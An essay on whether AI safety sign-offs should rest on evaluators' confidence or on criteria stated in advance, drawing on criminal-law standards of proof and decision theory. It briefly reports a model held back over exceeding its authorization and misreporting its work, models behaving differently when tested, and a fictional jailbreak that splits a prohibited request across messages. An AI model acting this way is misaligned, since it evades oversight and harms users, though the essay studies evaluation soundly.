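# Standards of evidence for certifying AI systems as safe: evaluators' confidence or stated criteria

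## What is decided when an AI system is signed off as safe?

An AI safety sign-off is a decision by a named person or body to let an AI system proceed to further training, release or use because they judge it safe enough. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, make these decisions for each new model, and outside evaluators and public authorities increasingly take part. Whoever signs needs a standard of evidence, which is a rule for when a safety claim has enough support to act on.

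Under two competing rules, evaluators sign off an AI system either once they are confident that it is safe enough or once someone has produced evidence of a kind specified beforehand. Philosophers of law have long argued over the same choice in the courtroom, where a claim may count as proved because the judge has come to believe it or because the evidence meets a standard. The vocabulary in AI is still unsettled. For example, people use "certification" for three different acts.

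### Release decisions, audit opinions and certificates

A developer that decides to release a model is giving itself permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. An internal advisory group may review the result, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But the company making the decision also earns money from releasing the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues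 (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to pressure inside developers on safety teams to sign off early so that a launch can keep its date.

An outside auditor gives an opinion but does not decide whether a model is released. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as third parties verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They use "verify" to mean finding out whether a particular claim is true, and "evaluate" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The value of the auditor's opinion depends on what the auditor could see. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and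 Goodfire, each with its own assignment. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assignments are very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A favourable opinion reached on those terms would cover only the part of the company that the assessor examined.

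A certificate of conformity comes from an older practice, conformity assessment, which BSI, the British standards body, describes as demonstrating whether a product, service or organisation fulfils specified requirements. The standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020 provides the international vocabulary for this work. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces the standard's definition of the final step, in which someone decides that the requirements have been shown to be met and issues a statement saying so. According to a note in the entry, the statement gives no legal guarantee by itself, though a law can make one a condition of sale. In the strict sense, only a third party can certify, according to the companion entry, Gaia-X's *Certification*; a company that attests to its own product makes a "declaration". Under these definitions, hardly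 any AI release decisions are certifications, and a decision made without a list of specified requirements is not a declaration either.

The certificate is therefore based on stated criteria. Its holder has met the listed requirements, and whoever wrote the list must judge whether they are enough for safety. Release decisions combine stated criteria with judgment. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, the company sets in advance the test scores that indicate a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability, then makes the final determination by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

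### How safe, and how well shown

A risk threshold is the level of risk that a decision-maker will tolerate. It sets how safe the system must be, but not how strong the evidence of that safety must be. These requirements are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as probabilities.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, separate the risk threshold from confidence in a worked illustration. Their imagined developer sets its risk threshold by counting a risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer separately explains how confident it is that each of its claims is true. One company might be 60% confident that its system stays below 1 in 10 million, while another is 99.9% confident that its system stays below 1 in 100. The first company has the stricter threshold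 but much weaker evidence that it meets its threshold, and tightening the threshold further would not strengthen that evidence.

In spring 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, disputed the evidence behind a safety claim by Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a "very low" risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this.

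Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because models scored so high on most of its tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer provide evidence that a capability was missing. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tooling, could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as under 50%, and METR pointed out that this didn't distinguish a chance near zero from one near 50%. METR based its own agreement on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had substantially automated any risky field of science.

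A disagreement about method matters even when the parties reach the same conclusion, because the developer will use its method again on the next model. The staff could have given the same answer even if they had believed there was a 40% chance of the model replacing a researcher.

### Confidence, criteria and safety cases

Confidence is how sure an evaluator is that a claim is true, expressed in words ("we are fairly certain") or as a probability. A stated criterion is a condition on the evidence that someone writes down before the decision and others can check. METR suggested that future surveys include an option near "<1% chance" or let respondents give any percentage. If Anthropic committed in advance to relying on a survey only if its form had such an option, that would be a stated criterion. Anyone with the form could check whether the survey met it, regardless of their opinion of the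 model.

Much of the evidence in AI safety is used to support a rule-out, a finding that a system lacks a dangerous capability or stays below a risk threshold. Evaluators may be unable to rule out a danger without having shown that it exists. OpenAI at first judged that its model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability it labels Critical. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the model did reach that level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Until then, OpenAI had to decide how to treat the model without having established or excluded the capability.

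Developers and regulators increasingly want the evidence presented as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into an objective (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Unlike a folder of test results or a checklist of good practice, a safety case requires the developer to explain why the results are sufficient for the conclusion. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any large run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) continues, but treated full safety cases as a future goal.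 Readers can judge a safety case by how confident it leaves them or by checking it against criteria, so using one does not settle the choice between the two kinds of rule. How best to assess safety cases is also disputed.

### Who has to prove what

A sign-off decision can wrongly approve a system that is not safe enough or wrongly refuse one that is. With the same evidence, a stricter rule leads to fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful refusals, and only better evidence can reduce both. Wrongful refusals are also harder to discover. A wrongful approval may come to light through an incident, but if GPT-6.1 Astra was in fact safe enough to release, the public has little chance of learning it, because an unreleased model builds up no record of use.

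When evidence is thin, the burden of proof determines which mistake happens by default. In a safety case, the developer bears that burden. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. OpenAI has at times followed the same principle, treating models as over a capability threshold because it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence that they had crossed it. If critics bore the burden instead, a model would be released unless they could show that it was dangerous, and a developer that did little testing would face little risk of being blocked.

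Finding no evidence that a system is dangerous therefore does not show that it is safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety assurance, object that AI safety cases tend to present a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions its makers took throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument. This is a fair criticism of a case that rests on testing alone, though it does not settle how strongly a clean test supports a claim of safety.

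AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, argued in 2024 that a failed search for danger deserves trust only if there is a positive argument that the search was reliable. If a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) found nothing, evaluators need to know that its members were capable and had good reason to try hard. For example, suppose the chance of a serious flaw is 50% before the search, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would catch such a flaw nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%. If it would catch the flaw only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 47%.

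AI systems are hard to test reliably. OpenAI treats the abilities a model shows in a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better prompting or tools may later draw out more. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a concern evaluators raised in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### Model M and two rules for signing

In a fictional example, the developer of Model M, a general-purpose assistant, claims that M with its safeguards complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests. A prohibited request is one for help that the developer's policy forbids, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. The rate refers to the prohibited requests that users would send after release. The people involved all accept 1 in 1,000 as the risk threshold and disagree only about when to sign off.

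The confidence rule is: sign when the evaluators are at least 95% confident that the claim is true.

The criteria rule is: sign when M has passed these named tests and the developer has answered these named objections.

- Test 1: M refuses all of 3,000 prohibited requests, which an outside body has drawn at random from a catalogue that the developer has not seen.
- Test 2: An outside red team attacks M for 20 working days and finds no method that makes it comply repeatedly.
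- Objection 1: M may have met the test requests, or close copies of them, during training. The developer answers by filing a search of the training data that finds none.
- Objection 2: M may recognise tests and behave better in them than in ordinary use. The developer answers by filing a comparison with logs of M's use by staff, which shows no difference.

Suppose that M passes both tests and the developer files both answers. After the red team has left, one of the evaluators tries an attack that is not on the list. She spreads a prohibited request over several harmless-looking messages, and M complies in 2 of 40 attempts. Nobody knows how often real users would do this, and the evaluators' confidence in the claim drops to 70%. The confidence rule now requires them to refuse, while the criteria rule requires them to sign because M has met every condition. If users rarely split their requests,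 the claim may well be true and a refusal would be wrongful, but if the technique spreads, an approval would be wrongful.

The rules can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose M shares its safeguards with two earlier models that the same evaluators have studied for years, and they are 97% confident in the claim, but the red team got only 4 of its 20 days before the planned release. The evaluators would sign under the confidence rule and refuse under the criteria rule. Real evaluations can be this short. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, said in its disclosure on Astra that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days and received four. A voluntary standard among evaluators notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

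The first question is whether sign-off should depend on the evaluators' confidence that M is safe enough or on evidence that meets criteria stated in advance. Whether test results can yield a figure like 95% is a separate question for probability theory. Confidence can reflect everything the evaluators know, including the split messages that nobody thought to list, but two competent teams may draw different figures from the same file, and an outsider has no simple way to tell which is right. Stated criteria let an outsider check the decision and prevent a developer in a hurry from lowering the standard after seeing the results, but they can cover only the dangers that their writers foresaw.

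## Is a claim proved when the judge is convinced or when the evidence meets a standard?

Criminal courts have used both kinds of rule. Most now treat guilt as proved once the people judging the case are sure enough of it, so their standard of evidence (in legal terms, the "standard of proof") is a confidence rule. For several centuries before that, judges across much of continental Europe could convict only on kinds of evidence fixed in advance, whatever they believed. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, argued from 2003 onwards that the modern rule is not a standard at all. His argument and the replies to it are relevant to the choice facing Model M's evaluators, although a safety sign-off differs from a verdict in important ways.

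### Proof as a state of mind

The plainest example is France, which tries the most serious crimes in assize courts, where professional judges and jurors decide together. Before they deliberate, the presiding judge reads them an instruction from article 353 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. In the wording quoted in the French Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2011-113/115 QPC of 1 April 2011*, judges and jurors do not have to explain their findings, and no rules determine when evidence is sufficient. They must ask themselves, in silence, what impression the evidence has made on their reason, and then answer only whether they have an *intime conviction*, a sincere inner conviction, that the accused is guilty. Each votes yes or no by secret written ballot.

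Judges must still be convinced by evidence from the trial. Article 427 of the same code, which a deputy cited in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 50093*, allows any kind of evidence to establish an offence, but judges may rely only on evidence that the parties have produced and argued over in front of them. A juror convinced by a newspaper article may not convict on that basis.

American jurors are told to convict only if they find guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt". In *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described this standard partly as a test of the juror, though the wording sounds more like a test of the evidence. The Court wrote that the standard impresses on whoever decides the facts the need to reach "a subjective state of near certitude". Laudan quotes this phrase as proof that American law defines guilt by the juror's feelings.

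The same judgment also limits those feelings. The Court held that a reasonable doubt must at least be based on reason, and that a conviction cannot stand if no rational person could have reached it on the evidence. Judges who review a conviction therefore read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational fact-finder could have been convinced, not whether they are convinced themselves. In this case the appeals court had pointed out that the defendant reloaded his gun after firing warning shots and then hit the victim twice, and the Supreme Court let the conviction stand. The American rule thus depends on whether the fact-finder is convinced, within wide limits.

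Many judges explain reasonable doubt to jurors by describing a state of mind. Under a widely used federal instruction, jurors must be "firmly convinced", and English judges tell them that they must be sure. Shapiro and Muth (2021) report in *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* that Californian judges tell jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt leaves them with "an abiding conviction" that the charge is true. Shapiro and Muth also report that some American jurisdictions require judges to define the phrase, some allow it and some forbid it.

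One trial judge told jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was whatever they determined it to be in their own heart, soul and spirit. A federal appeals court found that instruction unconstitutional in 1999, so American law rejects a purely private standard when a judge states it openly. But the standard is no less private when judges leave the phrase undefined. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) reports that numerous studies of mock juries and surveys of judges have found that people understand the phrase in very different ways. Two defendants facing much the same evidence can get different verdicts for that reason alone.

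### Laudan's argument

In *Is Reasonable Doubt Reasonable?* (2003), Laudan, a philosopher of science, collected American judges' and jurists' explanations of "reasonable doubt". Some equated proof beyond reasonable doubt with the confidence people want before making an important decision in their own lives. Others described a doubt that would make a prudent person hesitate, an abiding conviction of guilt, a doubt for which one could give a reason, or a high probability. Some called the meaning self-evident. Laudan concluded that these were different levels of proof, and that courts had at some point faulted each of them. He thought it was a worse problem that they mostly described the juror's state of mind and left out the evidence.

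He set out the deeper objection in *Por qué un estándar de prueba subjetivo y ambiguo no es un estándar* (2005), and again in his book *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006). He argues that a standard of proof should tell people when the evidence supports a conclusion well enough to accept it. Clinical trials and epidemiological studies have standards of this kind, and researchers' confidence is supposed to follow from them. A juror has no such guide under a rule based on how convinced she is. She listens to the testimony, and if she ends up sure enough, the law treats the case as proved. She isn't told what sort of inference would justify being sure, and nobody checks how she got there.

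This reverses the order, Laudan argues. Whether she may be confident ought to depend on whether there is a proof, but under a conviction rule whether there is a proof depends on whether she is confident. He imagines telling mathematicians that from now on they will have proved a theorem as soon as they feel convinced that it is true, or telling researchers that they have shown one thing to cause another once they are very sure that it does. People would laugh at both proposals. Replacing "convinced" with "more than 90% sure" doesn't help, because the number would still report the juror's confidence without saying what should have produced it. (Laudan has other objections to numbers, including one about the juror's starting point, which belong with the question of probability.)

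The comparison with mathematics is a little unfair, because a mathematical proof guarantees its conclusion and Laudan grants that no legal standard could do that. But the example from medicine supports his point well enough. A team would not get a drug approved by reporting that its members felt certain it was effective if they could not say which results had convinced them.

Defenders of the conviction rule can reply that it assumes reasonable jurors, who become sure only when the evidence warrants it. The Supreme Court seems to have had something like this in mind in *Jackson*. But the rule then depends on when the evidence warrants being sure, and jurors still have no guidance on when that is. The reply therefore doesn't answer Laudan's argument, though that argument leaves open whether anyone can write a better rule.

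### Three other standards

Laudan offers three candidate standards. Under standard A, jurors convict if there is credible evidence that would be hard to explain if the defendant were innocent, and no credible evidence that would be very hard to explain if he were guilty. Suppose the police find a stolen painting in a man's locked cellar, with his fingerprints on the frame. That is hard to explain if he had nothing to do with the theft. But suppose he is charged with taking the painting off the wall himself, and reliable camera footage puts him in another country that night. The footage is very hard to explain if he is guilty, so the jury has to acquit.

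He takes standard B from Ronald Allen, an American scholar of evidence law. Under this standard, jurors convict if the prosecution's story is plausible and they cannot think of a plausible one in which the defendant is innocent.

Under Standard C, the strictest, jurors convict only if the facts established by the prosecution refute every even slightly reasonable hypothesis of innocence that the jurors can think of. The standard comes from an instruction that federal judges used to give when a case rested on circumstantial evidence, meaning evidence from which the crime has to be inferred. The Supreme Court dropped that instruction in 1954 as confusing and incorrect, though Laudan notes that a version of it remained in use in California. The Court's position baffles him because he doesn't see how a juror could be sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt while accepting that a reasonable hypothesis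 of innocence still stands.

The three standards share an idea from the philosophy of science, that a hypothesis should be accepted when it has passed tests it would probably have failed if it were false. Evidence that merely fits the hypothesis is not enough. Laudan illustrates this with the claim that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. Geologists found a layer rich in iridium in rocks of the right age. A collision would explain that layer, but rival accounts, such as poorly ventilated dinosaur bodies, do not. Jurors using standard A similarly look for facts that the hypothesis of innocence cannot explain.

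Laudan is too optimistic in claiming that these standards leave little room for doubt about whether the evidence has met them. "Credible", "plausible" and "slightly reasonable" all need judgment, and under B and C the result depends on what a juror can imagine, so an unimaginative jury would convict more often than an inventive one. The standards' advantage is that jurors can discuss a disagreement about the evidence more usefully than one about how sure they feel. For example, if they disagree about whether someone else could have put the painting in the cellar, they can discuss who had a key.

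Laudan also admits that nobody has the data to show which rule makes fewer mistakes. He thinks there are plausible reasons to expect his standards to do better, and that researchers could settle the question by measurement. Until someone does, his case against the conviction rule is much stronger than his case for any particular replacement.

Laudan says that a juror who finds that the evidence meets standard C must convict, even if she still believes, perhaps perversely, that the defendant is innocent. Many people will find this hard to accept. He points out that jurors already have to set their beliefs aside when they think a defendant is guilty but the prosecution has not proved it, and says that if they can learn to do that, they can also learn to convict a defendant they believe is innocent.

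The two cases are less alike than he suggests. A juror who acquits someone she thinks guilty is saying only that the prosecution didn't prove its case, but if she convicts someone she thinks innocent, she declares that the defendant committed the crime, and the state may then imprison him for decades because of her vote.

### Why a verdict might need belief

Hock Lai Ho, a legal scholar in Singapore, bases his account of fact-finding on this difference. In *A Philosophy of Evidence Law* (2008), he treats a guilty verdict as an assertion. Whoever returns it tells the defendant and the public that the defendant committed the crime, and people who sincerely assert something present themselves as believing it. A court that announced guilt while its members privately thought otherwise would mislead everyone who relied on its word.

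Ho also objects to looking at trials only from the outside, as a system whose error rate a designer wants to lower. Someone who decides a case has to answer for what she does to the particular person before her. To her, "the criteria were met" sounds like a poor excuse for condemning a man she believes is innocent.

Ho argues that a court may find a fact only if the admissible evidence would justify belief in it strongly enough for what is at stake. Conviction alone is not enough, so a juror who has heard about an unlawfully obtained confession may have to acquit a defendant whom she firmly believes to be guilty. Ho therefore accepts Laudan's demand for justification, but he thinks that a court also needs belief.

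In *Belief, credence, and norms* (2014), the philosopher Lara Buchak uses blame to distinguish belief from confidence. She imagines someone who leaves a phone in a room with a man and a woman and returns to find it stolen. The owner knows nothing about either of them except that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, so the probability that the man took it is ten in eleven, or about 91%. Yet it would be wrong to blame him. The owner can be 91% confident that he did it without believing it, because the figure comes from facts about men in general and nothing connects him to this theft. Testimony from an eyewitness who was right no more than 91% of the time could make blame appropriate, since it would be about him.

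Buchak concludes that belief is more than a high degree of confidence, and that blame should follow belief. If a criminal conviction is a community's way of blaming someone, it should follow belief too. This supports requiring the judge to be convinced, rather than requiring only a high enough probability. But it doesn't answer Laudan's objection, because a person can believe something, in Buchak's full sense, for terrible reasons. On her argument and Ho's, a verdict requires both belief and good evidence.

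Another defence of conviction is that evidence varies too much for anyone to list all the combinations beforehand. Under the free evaluation of evidence, a court may consider almost any kind of evidence and give it the weight it deserves in the circumstances. Witnesses may be honest and mistaken, or dishonest about one thing and truthful about another, and a detail that means nothing in one case may decide the next. Leclerc, in *L'intime conviction du juge*, calls inner conviction a democratic norm of proof. He traces the idea to the debates of the Enlightenment and its name to the assembly that wrote France's first revolutionary constitution. He observes that people attack it whenever a jury's verdict looks like a mistake.

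### Can a general rule say when evidence is enough?

The legal philosopher Diego Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* (2020), accepts much of Laudan's criticism. He agrees that we can learn nothing about a juror's evidence from how confident she is. He mainly disagrees with Laudan about whether a general rule could do better.

Treating a claim as proved usually means acting on it, and how much evidence is enough depends on what happens if the action is a mistake. Someone deciding whether a café is open needs less evidence than someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Dei Vecchi infers that no purely factual test can determine when evidence is sufficient, because that is partly a practical judgment about the consequences of error.

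A legal system can leave this judgment to whoever decides each case, or it can make the judgment once for a whole class of cases and write the result into a general standard. Laudan wants a general standard. He agrees that society must first decide how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, and he thinks a standard can then express this choice in terms of evidence alone. Opinions on that choice vary widely. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Walen (2015) cites the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and the medieval philosopher Moses Maimonides, who put the number at a thousand.

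Dei Vecchi doubts that the translation into evidence can succeed, because whatever the rule says, someone must still decide whether the evidence in a case satisfies it well enough to justify the action. Suppose, under Standard C, that the only hypothesis of innocence left is that an unknown person with a copied key hid the painting in the cellar. With the same standard and the same evidence, a juror might dismiss that hypothesis if the penalty were a small fine but find it "slightly reasonable" if the penalty were twenty years in prison.

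He therefore reads "beyond a reasonable doubt" as requiring fact-finders first to assess the evidence rationally, and then to decide whether it is good enough for them to take responsibility for convicting this defendant, given what follows if they are wrong. Other people can check the first step by examining whether the evidence existed and whether the inferences hold, especially when trials are public and courts explain their decisions. The second step remains a judgment in the individual case, but it is now tied to the evidence.

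Dei Vecchi also points out that Laudan relies on what he condemns. In his later work, Laudan estimated that between 75% and 80% of acquittals at trial for violent crimes in the United States freed a guilty person, and he partly blamed the reasonable-doubt standard for being too strict. Dei Vecchi asks how a phrase with no fixed content can set too high a standard. Laudan's estimate drew in part on how confident prosecutors must be before they bring a case, as if their confidence tracked the evidence. It also drew on Scotland, where courts at the time could acquit with a verdict of "not proven" or "not guilty". In one year, 71% of the people acquitted of homicide received a "not proven" verdict. Laudan took that to mean that the jurors thought them probably guilty, but the jurors might just as well have meant anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

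This seriously weakens the estimate, but not the argument that confidence needs a justification, which Dei Vecchi is willing to grant. His point about practical judgment is more important, and it seems right about standards like A, B and C. But if he means it to cover every general rule, it goes too far, because some rules leave the person who applies them with hardly anything to weigh. European courts applied one such rule for centuries.

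### Two eyewitnesses or a confession

Under the Roman-canon law of proof, which developed in medieval Europe from Roman and Church law, a judge could convict someone of a serious crime on the testimony of two credible eyewitnesses or on the accused's confession. The judge's own belief made no difference. Laudan cites this rule as a genuine standard of proof, but a bad one. A lack of two witnesses doesn't indicate innocence, and a confession obtained by torture is weak evidence of guilt.

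John Langbein, an American legal historian, argues in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977) that courts' use of torture followed from their rules of proof. He begins with trial by ordeal, in which people left the verdict to God by, for example, having the accused carry a hot iron and seeing how the burn healed. In 1215 a Church council forbade priests to take part, and courts on the continent needed a new way of deciding guilt. Human judges would now decide instead of God, and the jurists wanted a rule so strict that it left judges little discretion. They required two eyewitnesses or a confession, which seemed to offer something close to certainty.

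But few murderers kill in front of two reliable witnesses, and circumstantial evidence could not replace those witnesses, however strong it was. If someone saw a man running from the victim's house, and he was found with the bloody dagger and the stolen goods, the judge still could not convict him of a capital crime. The only other acceptable proof was a confession, and people who face execution rarely confess voluntarily.

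The courts kept the rule and allowed judges to torture a suspect once there was what jurists counted as half of a full proof against him, such as one eyewitness or weighty circumstances. As safeguards, interrogators were supposed to avoid suggesting answers and to check the details a suspect gave, and he had to repeat his confession later, away from the instruments. If he took it back, however, they could torture him again. The jurists knew that people in pain will say what their interrogators want to hear.

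Langbein argues that a change in the law of proof had already made torture less necessary by the time Enlightenment writers denounced it and rulers abolished it in the eighteenth century. From the seventeenth century, courts increasingly imposed lesser punishments, such as the galleys or the workhouse, when the evidence persuaded the judges but fell short of the old requirement. Once judges could act on persuasive evidence of any kind, they had less need to force a confession.

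This history counts heavily against stated criteria that name the *items* of evidence a court must have. The items required by the old rule were scarce in exactly the cases where the authorities were most determined to convict. The authorities met the rule on paper by producing the required item in a way that destroyed its value as evidence. Laudan's standards instead describe how the evidence must *bear on* the claim and leave open what the evidence is. Under standard A, the dagger and the stolen goods could be enough to convict, and a confession under torture would count for little, since an innocent person might well have made it. Langbein's history therefore doesn't refute Laudan, but it suggests that the rule that leaves least to judgment may be the easiest to satisfy with worthless evidence.

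### Conviction with reasons attached

When French revolutionaries adopted inner conviction as the standard for a verdict, they gave up both fixed rules of proof and written explanations from the jury. European courts have since restored the explanations but not the rules.

A Belgian assize court convicted Richard Taxquet of taking part in the murder of the politician André Cools and sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The jury had answered 32 yes-or-no questions about the defendants, only four of which concerned Taxquet. He complained that he had no way of knowing why they had found him guilty. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that juries need not give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Precise questions to the jury can sometimes make that possible, but Taxquet could not tell from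 the questions put to his jury which evidence had persuaded them, so the Court found that his trial had been unfair.

A few months later two men challenged the French rules. The Constitutional Council upheld the rules in April 2011, though it accepted that the law may let courts omit reasons only where other guarantees exclude arbitrary decisions. It found such guarantees in French trial procedure. Judges and jurors heard all the evidence orally, with both sides present, and deliberated immediately afterwards. The court had to answer a separate question on each alleged fact, and each question had to be clear and specific to the case.

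Parliament went further that August. Since January 2012, assize courts have had to complete a sheet setting out the main elements that convinced them, as a deputy noted in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 4084*. If they convict, the sheet must set out the main incriminating evidence, according to the provision quoted in Zerouki-Cottin's *Vers une motivation de la peine par la cour d'assises en France ?* (2017). The current text of article 353, reproduced on the law firm site French Business Law, opens by making the old instruction subject to the duty to give reasons, but it still ends with the same single question.

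This is a middle position. French judges and jurors still convict because they are convinced, which meets Ho's demand that a court believe what it asserts. Other people can now see what convinced them, and a higher court can object if the evidence on the sheet was never presented to the trial court or could not support the verdict.

It still falls short of what Laudan wanted. A list of the evidence that convinced a court describes how its members became sure, and they may write it after they have decided. They don't have to explain why the evidence was enough or why they rejected other explanations. A court could write "the painting was in his cellar and his fingerprints were on the frame" and never mention the copied key, an omission that would leave the claim unproved under standard C.

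### From a verdict to a safety sign-off

Laudan's main point also applies outside courts. Walen describes a standard of proof as a practical test of whether an action is likely enough to be justified for someone to take it without blame. He applies this test to any action whose justification depends on facts the person doesn't know, and signing off on Model M is such an action. If the evaluators report 95% confidence in the claim about M, the developer still needs to know what entitles them to that confidence.

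A version of standard C would also have handled the split messages better than the criteria rule did. Suppose the evaluators may sign only if the evidence refutes every reasonable account on which M exceeds the threshold. One such account is that users will often spread a prohibited request over several messages. Nobody knows how common such requests will be, so the evidence does not refute this account and the evaluators must refuse to sign, even though M met every condition on the list. They also know that they next need an estimate of how often people split their requests. Standard C still has the weakness it has in court, because it gives no protection against an attack that none of the evaluators thinks of.

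Dei Vecchi's point also applies here. Whether an account is reasonable enough to hold up a release depends on how bad it would be if it were true, and evaluators will treat instructions for a nerve agent differently from instructions for picking a lock. A general standard can require evaluators to make that judgment, but it cannot specify the right answer for every model and every use.

The arguments for requiring belief apply only partly to certifying AI systems. Buchak's depends on blame, and nobody blames or praises an AI system by deciding whether to release it. Evaluators may properly act on general statistics that would be unacceptable grounds for convicting a person. If models with M's safeguards have failed in nine cases out of ten, that is a good reason to hold M back even before anyone has found a fault in it. Ho's argument still partly applies, because a company that announces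 that its model is safe enough is making an assertion, and the public will assume that the people who signed believe it. An evaluator who thinks M is dangerous but signs because it met every listed requirement misleads the public. She could avoid this by certifying only that M met the requirements, provided that nobody then presents her certificate as a judgment that M is safe.

Trials and sign-offs also deal with different kinds of fact. The jury in *Jackson* had to decide whether the defendant had planned the killing, and its verdict could not change what had happened. The claim about M concerns requests people have not yet sent, and its truth depends partly on the release itself, because a wider release gives more people a chance to find ways around the safeguards. But while a jury has to reach a verdict on the evidence the parties bring, evaluators can order another test, approve M for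 a small group of users first, or withdraw their approval if they find something new in the logs. They therefore have less excuse for treating thin evidence as good enough.

A criminal trial also has a different default from a safety approval, and overlooking this can do harm. When proof fails in a trial, the defendant goes free, because the state is threatening to punish someone who may have done nothing. Refusing to approve an AI system costs the developer money and may deprive users of something valuable, but it punishes no one, while a wrongful approval puts the risk on people who had no part in the decision. Approval should therefore not start from a presumption of innocence, and a safety case rightly leaves the burden of proof with the developer.

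## Can a probability serve as the standard?

Model M's evaluators certify it as safe when they are at least 95% confident that it is, but so far they have no reason for choosing 95% over 80% or 99.9%. The evaluators could derive a threshold using decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, by weighing how bad it would be to certify an unsafe system against how bad it would be to reject a safe one.

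### A threshold from the costs of error

Let A be the cost of a wrongful approval and R the cost of a wrongful refusal, in the same unit, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose the evaluators give probability p to the claim that M is safe enough. If they approve, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × A. If they refuse, the expected cost is p × R. Approving is cheaper when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, which rearranges to:

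p > A / (A + R)

If a wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the evaluators should sign only when their probability that the system is safe is above 99%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability above 50% is enough. Evaluators who set the threshold at 95% are acting as if a wrongful approval were 19 times as bad, whether or not they have considered that ratio.

Legal scholars have made the same calculation for criminal trials. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one gives 10/11, or about 91%. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, rounds this to 90% and notes that it roughly matches how judges in some surveys interpret reasonable doubt. The lower standard in civil cases, "more likely than not", fits disputes where a mistake either way is about equally bad.

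The formula has the advantage of separating two questions that Dei Vecchi found mixed together in "beyond a reasonable doubt": how likely the claim is and how much a mistake would matter. A commenter who teaches decision theory made this point in the discussion below Laudan's blog post *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*. He has his students assign losses to mistakes for different crimes and punishments. His students in Vermont generally assigned an infinite loss to executing an innocent person, and under the formula no evidence could then justify a death sentence. Similarly, if someone assigns an infinite loss to an AI catastrophe, the threshold becomes 100%, and evaluators can never certify a system because nobody can be completely certain. Anyone using the formula therefore has to assign a finite loss to the worst outcome, however distasteful that is.

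The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the true losses are 99 to 1, but the developer counts only a tenth of the harm to other people and all of its own lost revenue. Its ratio would then be 9.9 to 1, and it could quite sincerely sign at about 91% instead of 99%.

The formula also treats a model that barely exceeds the risk threshold as no worse than one that exceeds it a hundredfold, and it assumes that evaluators must decide now, when they could often run another test first. A more complicated calculation could address both problems, but it would still leave the bigger difficulty of how evaluators arrive at a value for p.

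### Whose probability, and from what starting point?

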